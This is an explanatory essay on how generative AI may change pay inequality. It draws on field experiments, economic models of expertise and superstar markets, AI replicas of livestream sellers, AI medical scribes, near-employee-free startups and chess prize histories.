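Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested people with a wider range of schooling. They asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution, using an email from an imaginary boss and several other sources of information. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about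 three quarters smaller. Everyone then answered more questions without AI. Among those who had used AI earlier, the less educated kept part of their gain but scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated.

These studies measured performance, which may not translate into pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual wages, although managers told them that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to their rank among people with similar education and the same access to AI, so a smaller performance gap between the education groups couldn't make the groups' pay more equal.

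The age of the AI matters too. The call-centre company introduced its tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and the tool used an early OpenAI GPT model. The Argentine experiment ran from September to November 2025 with GPT-4.1. Both systems are much weaker than today's best models, and both only assisted the person doing the work.

### Where stronger workers gained more

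Running a business takes more judgement than answering a support question. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a five-month experiment in which a random subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs could ask a GPT-4-based adviser for help. In the published version, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, and those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to follow, but didn't seem to differ in the questions they asked or the advice they got.

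Studies of programmers conflict. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which AI coding assistants helped the less experienced most. They also cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and others, in which experienced developers gained and those early in their careers benefited little. Experienced developers may be better at judging code they didn't write, and that skill could matter more as AI agents complete larger pieces of software by themselves. But these studies don't establish that agents caused the difference in results.

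Cruces and colleagues also mention a university debating competition where more able participants gained more from AI. Debating is closer than programming to the work that may stay human, because the audience watches people compete. A debater has to select an argument and deliver it well, and AI help with preparation may be more useful to someone who can already do both.

Some of these gaps may close with practice. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that the gains go to people who can state a goal clearly, judge an uncertain answer and refine it. In its experiment, training and simple guidance narrowed the differences between users without lowering their average performance.

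### What happened to top freelancers

Experiments like these compare workers with and without AI, but clients can also use AI instead of hiring anyone. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied the freelance website Upwork after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022. Freelancers in the most affected occupations got less work and earned less. The researchers explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that such effects appear early on a freelance site because clients hire people for short projects, while ordinary jobs combine many tasks under contracts that change slowly.

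Hui and colleagues found no evidence that freelancers with better past performance lost less income, and some suggestive evidence that the top freelancers lost more. That would make freelancers' earnings more equal while lowering them. For example, if a leading freelancer's monthly income fell from $5,000 to $4,000 and an ordinary one's from $1,000 to $900, the ratio between them would fall from 5 to about 4.4.

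On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on reputation once AI had made application letters less informative. The findings are compatible, because a good reputation can help someone win a job even as the number of jobs falls. The value of a reputation also depends on what it is for. A copywriter known for reliable product descriptions loses her advantage when AI writes them reliably, while a novelist whose readers want her next book may keep hers.

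### Whether AI takes the easy tasks or the hard ones

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson explain some of these differences by asking which of an occupation's tasks require expertise. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining workers spend more time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify for the job, so employment falls and pay rises. If the machine takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify, and the newcomers hold pay down.

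Their main example compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States over about 40 years. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them with difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over pricing and tracking, leaving mostly counting and stocking shelves. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. Online shopping also increased demand for warehouse work, so lower skill requirements may not account for all of that growth.

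Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how much specialised vocabulary was used to describe an occupation's tasks. When the expertise required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. They treat the number of tasks separately, because losing tasks can reduce demand for an occupation's workers whether the expertise required rises or falls.

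The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Writing routine code is a minor chore for a senior engineer but the main skill of a junior one, so AI that writes code could raise the senior's pay and lower the junior's. AI that could diagnose complex conditions might lower doctors' pay. It could also raise the pay of nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) by letting them take on work that only doctors do now, if licensing rules allowed it.

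This theory is mainly about an occupation's average pay. It can predict that nursing becomes harder to enter and better paid if AI takes over the paperwork, but it doesn't predict that a few nurses will then earn far more than their colleagues.

### Whether AI assists or works alone

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model the spread of pay more directly. Each person can solve some fraction z of the problems that come up at work. People who get stuck can ask an expert, and each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's working time. An expert can therefore support

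1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h is one half and the workers can each solve 60% of problems, she can support five of them. Alone, the five would solve three problems between them for every five they tried. With an expert who can solve 90% of problems, they solve 4.5. Competition between firms determines how the workers and the expert share the proceeds.

Ide and Talamàs then add two forms of AI. Autonomous AI can do the work or give advice. Non-autonomous AI can only advise, because of technical limits or regulation. In both cases there is more computing power than people can use.

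Suppose an AI can solve 85% of problems. If it's autonomous, a copy working alone produces 0.85 on average, so anyone who wants its advice has to pay 0.85 for its time. Two people who can't solve any problems themselves produce 1.7 with its help. After paying for the AI, they have 0.85 left, or 0.425 each. If the AI can only advise, the spare computing power has no other use, so the advice is free and each person keeps 0.85.

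Experts benefit more from autonomous AI than from AI that can only advise. Someone who can solve every problem can supervise 13.3 copies of an autonomous AI. With her help, each copy produces output worth 1 and costs 0.85, so she earns 2. If AI can only advise, she has to supervise people instead, and the AI's free advice has made them more expensive to hire.

The table gives everyone's pay in the model when h is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population, as in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations.

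| | Person who can solve no problems alone | Person who can solve 85% | Person who can solve all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% | 0.27 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

Without AI, the most knowledgeable person earns 4.4 times as much as the least knowledgeable. With advice-only AI, the ratio is 1.5. With the weaker autonomous AI, it is 7.5, because that AI competes with people who do routine work and draws the best experts away from helping them. The stronger autonomous AI raises pay for the least and most knowledgeable people but lowers it for people about as capable as the AI.

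Trials of AI assistants, such as the one in the call centre, fit the bottom row. Ide and Talamàs warn that the trials' results may not hold for AI that works alone. They cite a study of online job advertisements that found fewer openings for entry-level office jobs and more for executives after ChatGPT's release. One would expect this if firms saw AI as a basic co-worker, but other changes in the economy could have produced the same pattern.

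The model assumes that the best people still know more than the AI. If AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose from it. The assumption that they know more is becoming hard to defend for much knowledge work, but it matters less when the buyer wants a person. A patient who insists on a human nurse in effect limits AI to an advisory role at the bedside, which should bring nurses' performance closer together. A singer's audience limits AI on stage in the same way, but they don't pay mainly for her knowledge. She can also use autonomous AI for the work around the performance, perhaps replacing a small staff.

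### How complex the machines' tasks are

*Machines and Superstars* (Suh, 2023) uses a similar hierarchy to study how the complexity of automated tasks affects the highest incomes. In the model, people differ in skill, machines differ in the hardest problem they can solve, and managers handle the problems their subordinates can't solve.

If machines can solve only very simple problems, workers delegate those problems to machines and concentrate on harder ones. Workers then produce more, and their wages rise more than managers' wages, so income becomes less concentrated at the top. The most skilled managers may even be worse off, because their subordinates cost more to employ but are no more skilled than before.

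Once machines can solve problems as hard as those the workers solve, managers use machines alongside workers or in their place. Better subordinates ask fewer questions, so a manager can supervise more of them. By the formula above, with h at one half, she can supervise 10 subordinates who solve 80% of problems, or 20 who solve 90%. The most skilled managers gain most from a larger team, so they outbid the others for the best machines. Wages rise for managers, especially the best ones, and generally fall for workers.

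Suh suggests that this could explain why top income shares in the United States fell in the mid-twentieth century, when machines were simple, and rose after 1980 as computers and industrial robots spread. But taxes and union membership also changed over that period, and Suh doesn't separate their effects from those of technology.

By contrast, AI that can manage people helps the least skilled workers most in Suh's model, because a single program can supervise many workers at little cost. The gap between workers and managers narrows, but inequality rises among the remaining managers because the less skilled of them compete directly with the software.

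Much of the disagreement between the three theories disappears when AI is compared with a particular worker. AI that does only what she finds easy frees her for harder work. AI that can do her whole job competes with her, but AI that knows more than she does can help her if it only advises. The Kenyan trial fits this scheme less well, because the adviser made weaker entrepreneurs worse off, and none of the models allows for people who follow bad advice.

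### Why equal work can earn unequal pay

Even if AI made everyone equally good at a task, people might still earn very different amounts from it. A seller can also profit from a well-known name, a client list, useful data or a way of reaching customers, and AI may make these assets more valuable. Chen and Meng (2026) model this for firms in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*.

In Chen and Meng's model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If one worker produces 100 units and another 50, and AI adds 100 to each, the stronger worker's lead shrinks from 100% to 33%. But AI also makes a firm's data, computing power, distribution network and established routines more productive, and some firms own far more of these assets than others. A firm's profit is proportional to its assets raised to a power, which they put at 0.32 before AI and 0.72 after it. A firm with ten times a rival's assets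 would then make 5.2 times the rival's profit, up from 2.1 times. They assume that 10% more profit leads to about 2% more pay. The pay gap between two equally able workers, one at each firm, would therefore grow from 16% to 39%.

Chen and Meng calculate that AI would raise the overall Gini coefficient by 0.005, but they chose their model's parameters partly to produce that figure, so it isn't evidence that inequality will rise. Without that target, the Gini falls by 0.009. Even with the target, the plausible range is from a fall of 0.015 to a rise of 0.026. The direction also depends on how much profit firms share with their workers, and inequality falls in the model if AI becomes a cheap commodity that doesn't favour firms with large assets.

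They also examined wages in 635 US occupations between 2019 and 2023. Pay became slightly more unequal in occupations more exposed to AI, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance once they compared occupations within the same broad group. They acknowledge that these data can't test the model anyway, because an occupation combines tasks that AI equalises with tasks that it doesn't. The paper explains how performance and pay could move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish that this has happened.

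The assets in this model belong to firms, but a singer may own her name and mailing list. She would then keep all the profit from them instead of a small part. If her following behaved like a firm's assets, a singer with ten times as many fans as an equally good rival would go from earning 2.1 times as much as the rival to 5.2 times as much. These numbers come from a model of companies, so they are only illustrative. If a platform controls her access to fans, it may take much of the gain.

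Training AI on skilled workers' data can also transfer value away from them. The best call-centre agents supplied many of the examples the AI tool learned from, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether employers should pay workers for such data. If employers don't, the tool's owners can profit from the best agents' skill while those agents lose some of their advantage over colleagues. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, similarly argues that across the whole economy, wages could become more equal while total income becomes less equal, because automation raises the return on wealth.

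### Whether existing winner-take-all markets settle the question

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, expects AI to have little effect on inequality. *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* attributes income inequality mainly to basketball stars who earn $50 million and hedge fund managers who earn $500 million, and much less to doctors who earn half a million. ITIF argues that the stars and fund managers already work in winner-take-all markets, and that AI won't change this unless it can automate the work of the richest stock traders. It says eliminating half of the well-paid jobs in law or consulting would even reduce inequality, because fewer people would have high incomes and everyone else would pay less for those services.

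ITIF gives no data on how much of today's inequality comes from such markets. Even if it's right about them, inequality could rise if more people worked in them. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 workers are singers. Singers' pay averages $50,000 and follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, while everyone else earns exactly $50,000. The best-paid 1% of all workers then receive 1.6% of all pay. If 19,000 others become singers and the distribution of singers' pay stays the same, the top 1% receive 12%.

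That example assumes that audiences spend 20 times as much on singers, which may not happen. The call-centre workers who changed jobs mostly went into other office work. ITIF also expects nurses, plumbers, kindergarten teachers and firefighters to keep their jobs, none of whom can serve a million customers at once. If displaced workers went into those occupations instead, they would add few very large incomes. We therefore can't use ITIF's argument to predict how unequal human-only work will be without a forecast of which occupations people will enter and how many customers each worker can serve.

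## How far one person's work can be scaled

The number of customers a worker can serve depends on which part of the work AI takes over. A celebrity who sells goods on livestreams can let an AI replica appear in his place, so his hours no longer limit how much he sells. A doctor who uses AI to write her notes still has to see every patient, so she gains only some extra time. A therapist whose clients pay for her attention still has the same number of hours to sell, although the price of each hour can rise a lot.

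### Replicas that sell

On 15 June 2025, a digital avatar of Luo Yonghao, one of China's best-known livestream sellers, sold goods for more than six hours on Baidu's shopping platform, with a second avatar as co-host. The stream drew more than 13 million views and sales of over 55 million yuan ($7.66 million), according to TechNode (2025). In several categories of electronics and food, the avatars reportedly sold more than Luo had sold in person on the platform in May.

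The $7.66 million is gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods ordered, and most of that normally goes to the merchants. If the commission were 20%, for example, Luo, his co-host and any business partners would have about $1.5 million to divide. The comparison with May also favors the avatar, because Luo's own stream lasted just over four hours and the avatar's took place during China's big June shopping festival. Still, many people were willing to buy from a replica of someone they already knew, at least while it was a novelty.

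A replica matters most for work that someone previously had to redo for each buyer. Recorded entertainment has long been free of that limit. A livestream seller also reaches many viewers at once, but he can work for only one merchant at a time. If 20 merchants want a host for the same evening, the most popular host takes one booking and the other 19 go to other people. With replicas, he could take all 20. Sales wouldn't rise 20-fold, since the streams would compete for the same fans, but the other hosts could still lose their bookings. Local entertainers lost work in a similar way when television stations began to buy recorded shows.

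Replicas could also prolong careers by letting singers compete with newcomers for years after they stop performing. In Jones's model, longer careers concentrate income. If replicas cut the share of singers who drop out each year from 10% to 7%, while the remaining singers' incomes kept growing by 5% a year, the top 1%'s share of income would rise from 10% to 27%.

### Companies with almost no employees

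AI can also replace the staff around one person. The Israeli entrepreneur Maor Shlomo spent seven years building a data company with more than 100 employees, then set out to build a company with no employees. Nolan (2026) reports that he created Base44, which lets people make software by describing it to a chatbot, in four months, and that the website company Wix bought it for $80 million in June 2025. According to Calcalist, Base44 had 350,000 users and revenue of about $200,000 a month just before the sale. It had six employees, five of whom had joined 30 days earlier. CTech reported that Shlomo announced a profit of $189,000 shortly before the sale. Nolan's figure of nearly $1.5 million in revenue within a month of the launch is hard to reconcile with these numbers, unless it's an annual rate.

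Most of Shlomo's reward came from selling the company. Globes' *Wix pays $38m earnout payments for Base44* puts the total price at about $92 million, with $18 million paid in cash near the signing and the rest dependent on meeting targets. In the first quarter of 2026, Shlomo and some employees received another $38 million in Wix shares. In national income terms, this is mostly a return on ownership, although Shlomo's own work created what he owned.

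Base44's revenue now goes to Wix. Wix says that Base44's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $100 million nine months after the purchase. By mid-May 2026 it was approaching $150 million, according to Globes. Wix spent $90 million on advertising in the first quarter, not counting a Super Bowl campaign, and said it was responding to demand for Base44. By comparison, subscriptions worth $150 million a year bring in less than $38 million a quarter. Shlomo told Calcalist that AI now writes the code and fixes the bugs, and that "the only thing you still need is to pay for ads." A large advertising budget or an existing following becomes a bigger advantage if everyone can make a product without a team.

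The American company Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, has much larger sales. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) describes the newspaper's profile of the company, which gave projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026 and two full-time employees, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. The newspaper said it had checked Medvi's revenue and profits. The resulting figure of $900 million per employee is misleading because Medvi also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, and two other companies provide the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi has to pay all of them out of its sales, so the brothers' income is much smaller than the revenue.

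Medvi's marketing makes it a doubtful model for anyone else. In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration wrote in a warning letter addressed to Medvi that claims on a website falsely implied the agency had approved or evaluated the company's drugs. Medvi says the website belonged to a marketing affiliate and that it never received the letter. Buntz searched for the company's name and found more than 5,000 active Facebook advertisements, many of them under the names of doctors who appear not to exist. Gallagher says Medvi requires advertisers to disclose AI portrayals of doctors and works to remove advertisements that break this rule. Some of the sales may therefore have come from patients who trusted the advertisements because they seemed to come from human doctors.

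Neither company sells its founder's presence. Base44's customers don't care who wrote the software, so these cases don't show how far a singer or teacher could expand. They are more informative about costs. Suppose a successful singer takes in $500,000 a year and pays $200,000 of it to a manager, an editor and a bookkeeper. If AI cuts that bill to $50,000, her income rises from $300,000 to $450,000 with no extra listeners. A singer who takes in $30,000 and does everything herself saves time but no money. The first singer's income goes from 10 times the second's to 15 times, and the people who worked for the first singer lose their jobs.

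### When copies reduce the value of the original

Luo's viewers wanted to buy things, so a convincing salesman was enough. A fan who pays for a video call with a singer wants to talk to the actual singer, so a replica may be worth little. The replica may also make the real call less special, much as extra copies lowered the value of human-made art prints.

A replica can still raise a famous singer's income even if it lowers the price of her real calls. In another example with invented numbers, she sells 1,000 video calls a year at $200 each and earns $200,000, while a less famous singer sells 1,000 at $50 and earns $50,000. Either of them could also sell calls with a replica at $5, but doing so would halve the price of her real calls. The famous singer has enough fans to sell 50,000 replica calls, which bring in $250,000 on top of the $100,000 she still earns from real ones. The other singer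 could sell only 2,000 replica calls and her income would fall to $35,000, so she doesn't offer them. The famous singer used to earn four times as much as the other singer and now earns seven times as much.

The less famous singer could lose out even if she never makes a replica. Once fans know that convincing replicas exist, they may doubt whether any singer's call is real. If this halves the price of her calls too, she earns $25,000, or $35,000 if she also offers a replica. She would need a way to prove that she is really on the call. A live show proves the performer's presence automatically, which may be why performers whose fans mainly want their presence have less to gain from copies of themselves and are less threatened by copies of others.

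Contracts can determine who owns a replica of a person and how often it may appear, but they can't make fans value it. A replica completely removes the limit on how far that person's work can be scaled only when buyers care about the result or the name. If they care about the person's time, the replica is a different and cheaper product.

### When AI does only the paperwork

Doctors provide the best evidence of what happens when AI takes over support tasks and leaves the client to a human. Many now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 doctors and other clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Compared with clinicians who had no scribe, those with one spent 16 fewer minutes on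 documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week, a 1.7% increase on an average of about 28. Both groups saw fewer patients over time, but the number fell less for clinicians with scribes. At four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Sixteen minutes is 3.3% of eight hours. If the clinicians had spent all the saved time seeing patients at their usual pace, they would have seen about 0.9 more patients a week, so only about half of that time seems to have gone into extra visits. Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes and saw one more patient a week.

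The extra visits brought in about $167 a month per clinician, or $2,000 a year. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reports a larger gain from a study of 1,565 of its physicians. Those with scribes billed for 5.8% more work, worth about $3,044 a year. Billed work can grow faster than the number of patients because a more complicated visit counts for more. Both figures are revenue from treating patients, and a salaried doctor may receive none of it.

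These are early tools, and better ones could save much more time. Before they had scribes, the clinicians in Rotenstein and colleagues' study spent 2.7 hours on documentation for every eight hours of appointments. If AI eliminated all of that work, a doctor who writes notes after seeing patients could use the 2.7 hours for more appointments and see a third more people. One who writes notes during appointments could shorten each appointment and see about 50% more. A doctor who sees 28 patients a week could then see about 38 to 42. The increase would be smaller if the doctor got tired or had other new work to do. Seeing more patients may also be a poor use of the time. *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, in The Medical Republic, quotes a commentary warning that health systems could squander the benefits this way.

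The same arithmetic applies to other work with clients. If support tasks take up a fraction s of a person's working time and AI removes them all, the number of clients can grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − s).

A therapist who spends a quarter of her week on notes and billing could see a third more clients if AI did that work. If she spends half her week on it, she could see twice as many. She could see ten times as many only if paperwork now takes up 90% of her time. If AI marks homework for a schoolteacher, she gets her evenings back, but she may not gain any pupils, because the school sets her timetable and class sizes.

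This kind of growth doesn't favour the best practitioners much. If every therapist can see a third more clients, the ratios between their incomes stay the same, as they do when Rosen's cost parameter falls for everyone. But unless more people come for therapy, a quarter of the therapists will have no clients, probably the ones clients like least. Where waiting lists are long, therapists could use the extra capacity to treat people who now go without.

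A larger change would come if clients accepted less of the human's time. A doctor who joined an AI-led consultation for ten minutes could see six times as many patients as one who stayed for an hour. AI would then do part of what the patient used to pay a person for, and whether the patient accepts that depends on why they wanted a person.

### When the person's hour is the product

Fixed hours limit how many clients a therapist or tutor can see, but not how much each client pays. Suppose plenty of tutors will work for $50 a lesson, and one tutor is 5% better than the rest. Families that value an ordinary lesson at $100 value hers at $105, so if more of them want her than she can teach, they will bid her price up to $55. If the families instead value an ordinary lesson at $1,000, they value hers at $1,050 and will bid her price up to $100. The other tutors still earn $50 a lesson because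 there are plenty of them. Her pay therefore goes from 10% above theirs to 100% above, although she is no better than before and teaches no more pupils.

The result depends on families being unable to make up for lower quality by buying more hours. If 5% more time with an ordinary tutor were as good as having the better tutor, families could buy it for $2.50, and the better tutor couldn't charge more than $52.50, however rich they were. Extra hours with someone else are a poor substitute for a better surgeon or a therapist the patient trusts.

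Very high incomes are possible in this way, but only with very rich clients. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week for 50 weeks a year would have to charge $8,000 a session to take in $10 million. A singer can take in the same amount by charging a million listeners $10 each. The number of clients who can pay $8,000 a session limits how many therapists can earn this much.

### How rich buyers widen pay gaps among doctors

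Gottlieb, Hémous and colleagues (2025), in *The Spillover Effects of Top Income Inequality*, build a formal version of this idea and test it on American doctors. In their basic model, patients differ in income and doctors differ in ability. Each patient has one doctor, and every doctor treats the same number of patients. The richest patients outbid the others for the best doctors. A patient's satisfaction is

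z^β × c^(1−β),

where z is the quality of the doctor, c is the amount of everything else the patient consumes, and β measures how much health care matters. With these preferences, rich patients all spend about the same fraction of their income on their doctor. Near the top, a doctor whose patients are twice as rich therefore earns twice as much, and doctors' incomes end up with the same tail exponent as their patients' incomes. If the patients' exponent fell from 3 to 2, the doctors' would too. In a full Pareto distribution, that would double the share of the top 1% of doctors from 5% to 10%.

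The spread of ability among doctors drops out of this result altogether. If there are many outstanding doctors, they compete for the same rich patients. In a more general version of the model, the spread of ability matters, but sometimes in a surprising direction. Let D, P and S be the inverse of the tail exponents for doctors' incomes, patients' incomes and doctors' ability, so that a higher number means more inequality. Then

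D = P/ε + (1 − 1/ε) × S,

where ε describes how easily other goods make up for worse health care. If ε is 0.5, this becomes 2P − S. With P at 0.40 and S at 0.50, D is 0.30. If patients' incomes become more unequal and P rises to 0.45, D rises to 0.40, which is twice the increase.

If AI narrows the differences between top doctors, so that S falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while P stays at 0.40, D rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and doctors' pay becomes more unequal. This happens because outstanding doctors become scarcer and rich patients compete harder for those who remain. Pay can't keep growing more unequal indefinitely as skills converge, since equally good doctors couldn't charge different prices. But this is another reason why narrowing skill differences needn't make pay more equal.

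Gottlieb and colleagues tested for spillovers using census data on the 50 most populous US labour markets from 1980 to 2012. Comparing doctors' pay with local inequality could mislead, because a tax change or a local boom might affect everyone at once. So they predicted each area's inequality from the jobs its high earners held in 1980 and from later pay trends in those jobs in the rest of the country. For example, an area with many financial managers in 1980 would become more unequal as financial managers' pay became more unequal nationally, for reasons unrelated to the area's doctors.

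The table shows how much inequality among an occupation's high earners rose for each one-unit rise in inequality among other local high earners. Both are measured by the inverse tail exponent. An estimate of 2 means that if the local figure rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the occupation's figure rises by 0.10.

| Occupation | Estimated spillover | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.29 | 1.06 to 3.52 |
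| Dentists | 2.27 | 0.45 to 4.09 |
| Real estate agents | 1.71 | 0.44 to 2.98 |
| Therapists, psychologists, vets, optometrists and similar | 1.16 | 0.06 to 2.26 |
| Registered nurses | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.75 |
| School teachers | −0.44 | −1.69 to 0.81 |
| Engineers | −0.09 | −0.68 to 0.50 |

The pattern mostly fits the theory. Doctors, dentists and estate agents serve individual local customers, who can choose whom to hire. Engineers usually work for firms, so rich neighbours don't bid for their time. Across 30 common high-paying occupations, spillovers also tended to be stronger where customer service mattered more and weaker where the work could move abroad.

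Patients and pupils rarely choose a particular nurse or teacher and pay her directly, which may explain why the estimates for these occupations are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimates also cover only the best-paid tenth of local earners, which excludes most nurses and teachers. The estimate for therapists and similar occupations is limited by small samples, with fewer than 20 people in about 60% of the combinations of occupation, area and year.

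Airline pilots, computer systems analysts and office supervisors unexpectedly showed spillovers too, though they don't sell their services to local households. Gottlieb and colleagues consider these false positives and note that testing so many occupations should produce two or three. That explanation is plausible for the pilots but less convincing for the office supervisors, whose result was statistically the strongest of all 30.

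If the theory is right, AI could make pay more unequal among people whose own work it hardly changes. If it makes the owners of AI companies much richer, they will compete for the best surgeons, tutors and therapists, who will charge more for the same hours. This also adds to overall inequality, since physicians alone make up 13% of the best-paid 1% of American wage earners. In a simulation based on New York State, spillovers to doctors increased an initial rise in top inequality by 16%. Living standards diverge less than incomes do, because the rich pay more for the same doctors.

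Remote appointments would extend these effects. In the model, if some rich patients in every region can buy care elsewhere, top doctors everywhere serve a market as unequal as the most unequal region. A gifted therapist in a poor town could then charge what clients in San Francisco pay, and her neighbours would have to pay the same or find another therapist.

Extra capacity has a less certain effect. When tools let the best doctors treat more patients, those doctors can earn more from the extra patients, as in Rosen's theory, but top-quality care also becomes less scarce and its price falls. Gottlieb and colleagues show that greater flexibility in how many patients a doctor treats widens the gaps only if ε times the patients' tail exponent is above 1. That exponent was about 2.4 in the United States in 2012, and the estimate for physicians in the table implies an ε of about 0.44. The product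 is just over 1, so the two effects nearly cancel out. An alternative estimate, which doesn't control for local population and average income, gives about 1.5, so more capacity would widen the gaps. Under either estimate, an AI scribe is unlikely to give doctors superstar earnings.

### What official pay figures show so far

Pay is still far less concentrated among people who sell their hours than among performers. In official figures for May 2024, pay at the 90th percentile was 1.4 times the median for nurses and 2.5 times for musicians and singers. Epoch AI puts the same ratio at 4.2 for actors.

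Doctors and dentists have larger gaps at the very top, but these are still smaller than in music. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, a physician at the 98th percentile earned 1.7 times as much as one at the 90th in 2012, up from 1.5 times in 1980. The 2012 ratio was also 1.7 for dentists, 2.2 for real estate agents and 2.0 for all American wage earners. Spotify's counts of artists who generate between $100,000 and $1 million imply a tail exponent of 0.96. If physicians' incomes had that exponent, their ratio would be above 5.

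Wage surveys probably understate inequality in personal services too, because they often leave out self-employed workers such as hairdressers who rent a chair and therapists in private practice. The figures may therefore miss both the best hairdressers, who have enough loyal clients to work for themselves, and those who struggle to find enough clients. Gottlieb and colleagues checked this for three occupations by adding business income to wages. The estimated spillovers remained similar for physicians and dentists but fell by about 40% for real estate agents.

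Pay scales, as well as limited capacity, keep pay even. Many schools pay teachers according to experience and qualifications, so an outstanding teacher may earn no more than an average colleague. If she leaves to tutor rich families, she may earn several times as much with fewer pupils, because parents can now bid for her time.

### Whether more fields mean more winners

Rich buyers don't all want the same person, so more people could earn high incomes. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, argues that a society in which human presence is the scarce good won't have a single ranking of people. She draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as made up of fields, each with its own rules and hierarchy. People compete for status mainly with others in their own field, so a junior academic is more likely to envy a colleague's promotion than a hedge fund manager's bonus.

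Willemyns expects the number of fields to grow. When shops and broadcasters had limited space, a work had to appeal to many people in the same place. The internet let small, scattered audiences find one another, which is how marble racing gained fans around the world. AI could now make it cheap to produce things for such audiences. But Willemyns adds that more fields need not mean more winners in each. For example, the best reviewer of fountain pens may take most of a tiny audience and leave almost none for the tenth-best.

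The size of the fields matters as much as their number. Suppose audiences spend $100 million on performers, and the top performer in each field receives 20% of what people spend there. With one field, the top performer gets $20 million. With 100 equal fields, each field's top performer gets $200,000. With 10,000 equal fields, each gets only $2,000 and will need another job.

Cheaper production allows somewhat more winners. If a winner needs $50,000 to live on and spends $30,000 a year on production, her field must be worth at least $400,000, and the $100 million can support 250 winners. If AI cuts her production costs to $5,000, the field need only be worth $275,000, and the number of winners rises to 363. The same tools also make it easier for rivals to enter, so a winner may find it hard to keep her 20% share.

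Fields will also probably differ in size. If one of 100 fields attracts half the spending, its winner receives $10 million and the winners of the other 99 receive about $100,000 each. Willemyns also notes that some kinds of standing, such as fame, carry over between fields. A celebrity who takes up fountain pens may overtake a reviewer who has written about them for ten years, and a replica would make it easy for the celebrity to take up many hobbies at once.

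The number of Spotify artists with very large incomes has grown, which is consistent with more winners. But total spending on streaming grew too, and Spotify's figures don't show whether the new stars work in new genres or old ones. Willemyns's argument is also mainly about status, which doesn't have to come with income. Being the world's leading authority on marble racing may satisfy someone who has another source of income, but it won't satisfy someone who lost an office job and needs the money.

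Having more specialised fields would probably spread income more evenly in personal services than in entertainment. A therapist who specialises in stage fright has fewer close rivals than a general therapist and can charge more. But she can take only 25 sessions a week, however many musicians want to see her, so the second-best and tenth-best specialists will also have clients. A video about stage fright can reach any number of viewers, so the best one could take the whole audience.

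## Chess and Go after machines became stronger than people

Chess and Go are the closest existing cases of paid work that people kept after machines became better at it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. For some years, a strong chess player working with a chess program (an "engine") could still beat an engine on its own. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and won a 100-game match against the best existing engine without losing a game. It is no longer clear that a human partner improves an engine's play.

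People kept playing and watching because they enjoy seeing other people test human limits. Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million (Averre, 2026, *Chess is booming*). Some of those accounts must belong to people who tried the site once, but users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026.

### Title-match prizes before and after Deep Blue

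The prize fund for the world championship match peaked before machines overtook people. *How Much Money Do World Chess Champions Make?* (Pete) lists the funds up to 2014, and *Who Is The Biggest Prizewinner In Chess History?* (Green) converts enough historical prizes into 2022 dollars to allow a rough comparison. The 1972 match between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky was worth about $1.8 million in 2022 dollars. Garry Kasparov's $3 million match against Anatoly Karpov in 1990 was worth at least $5.8 million, and his $1.5 million match in 1995 about $2.9 million. The fund had therefore already fallen by at least half when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

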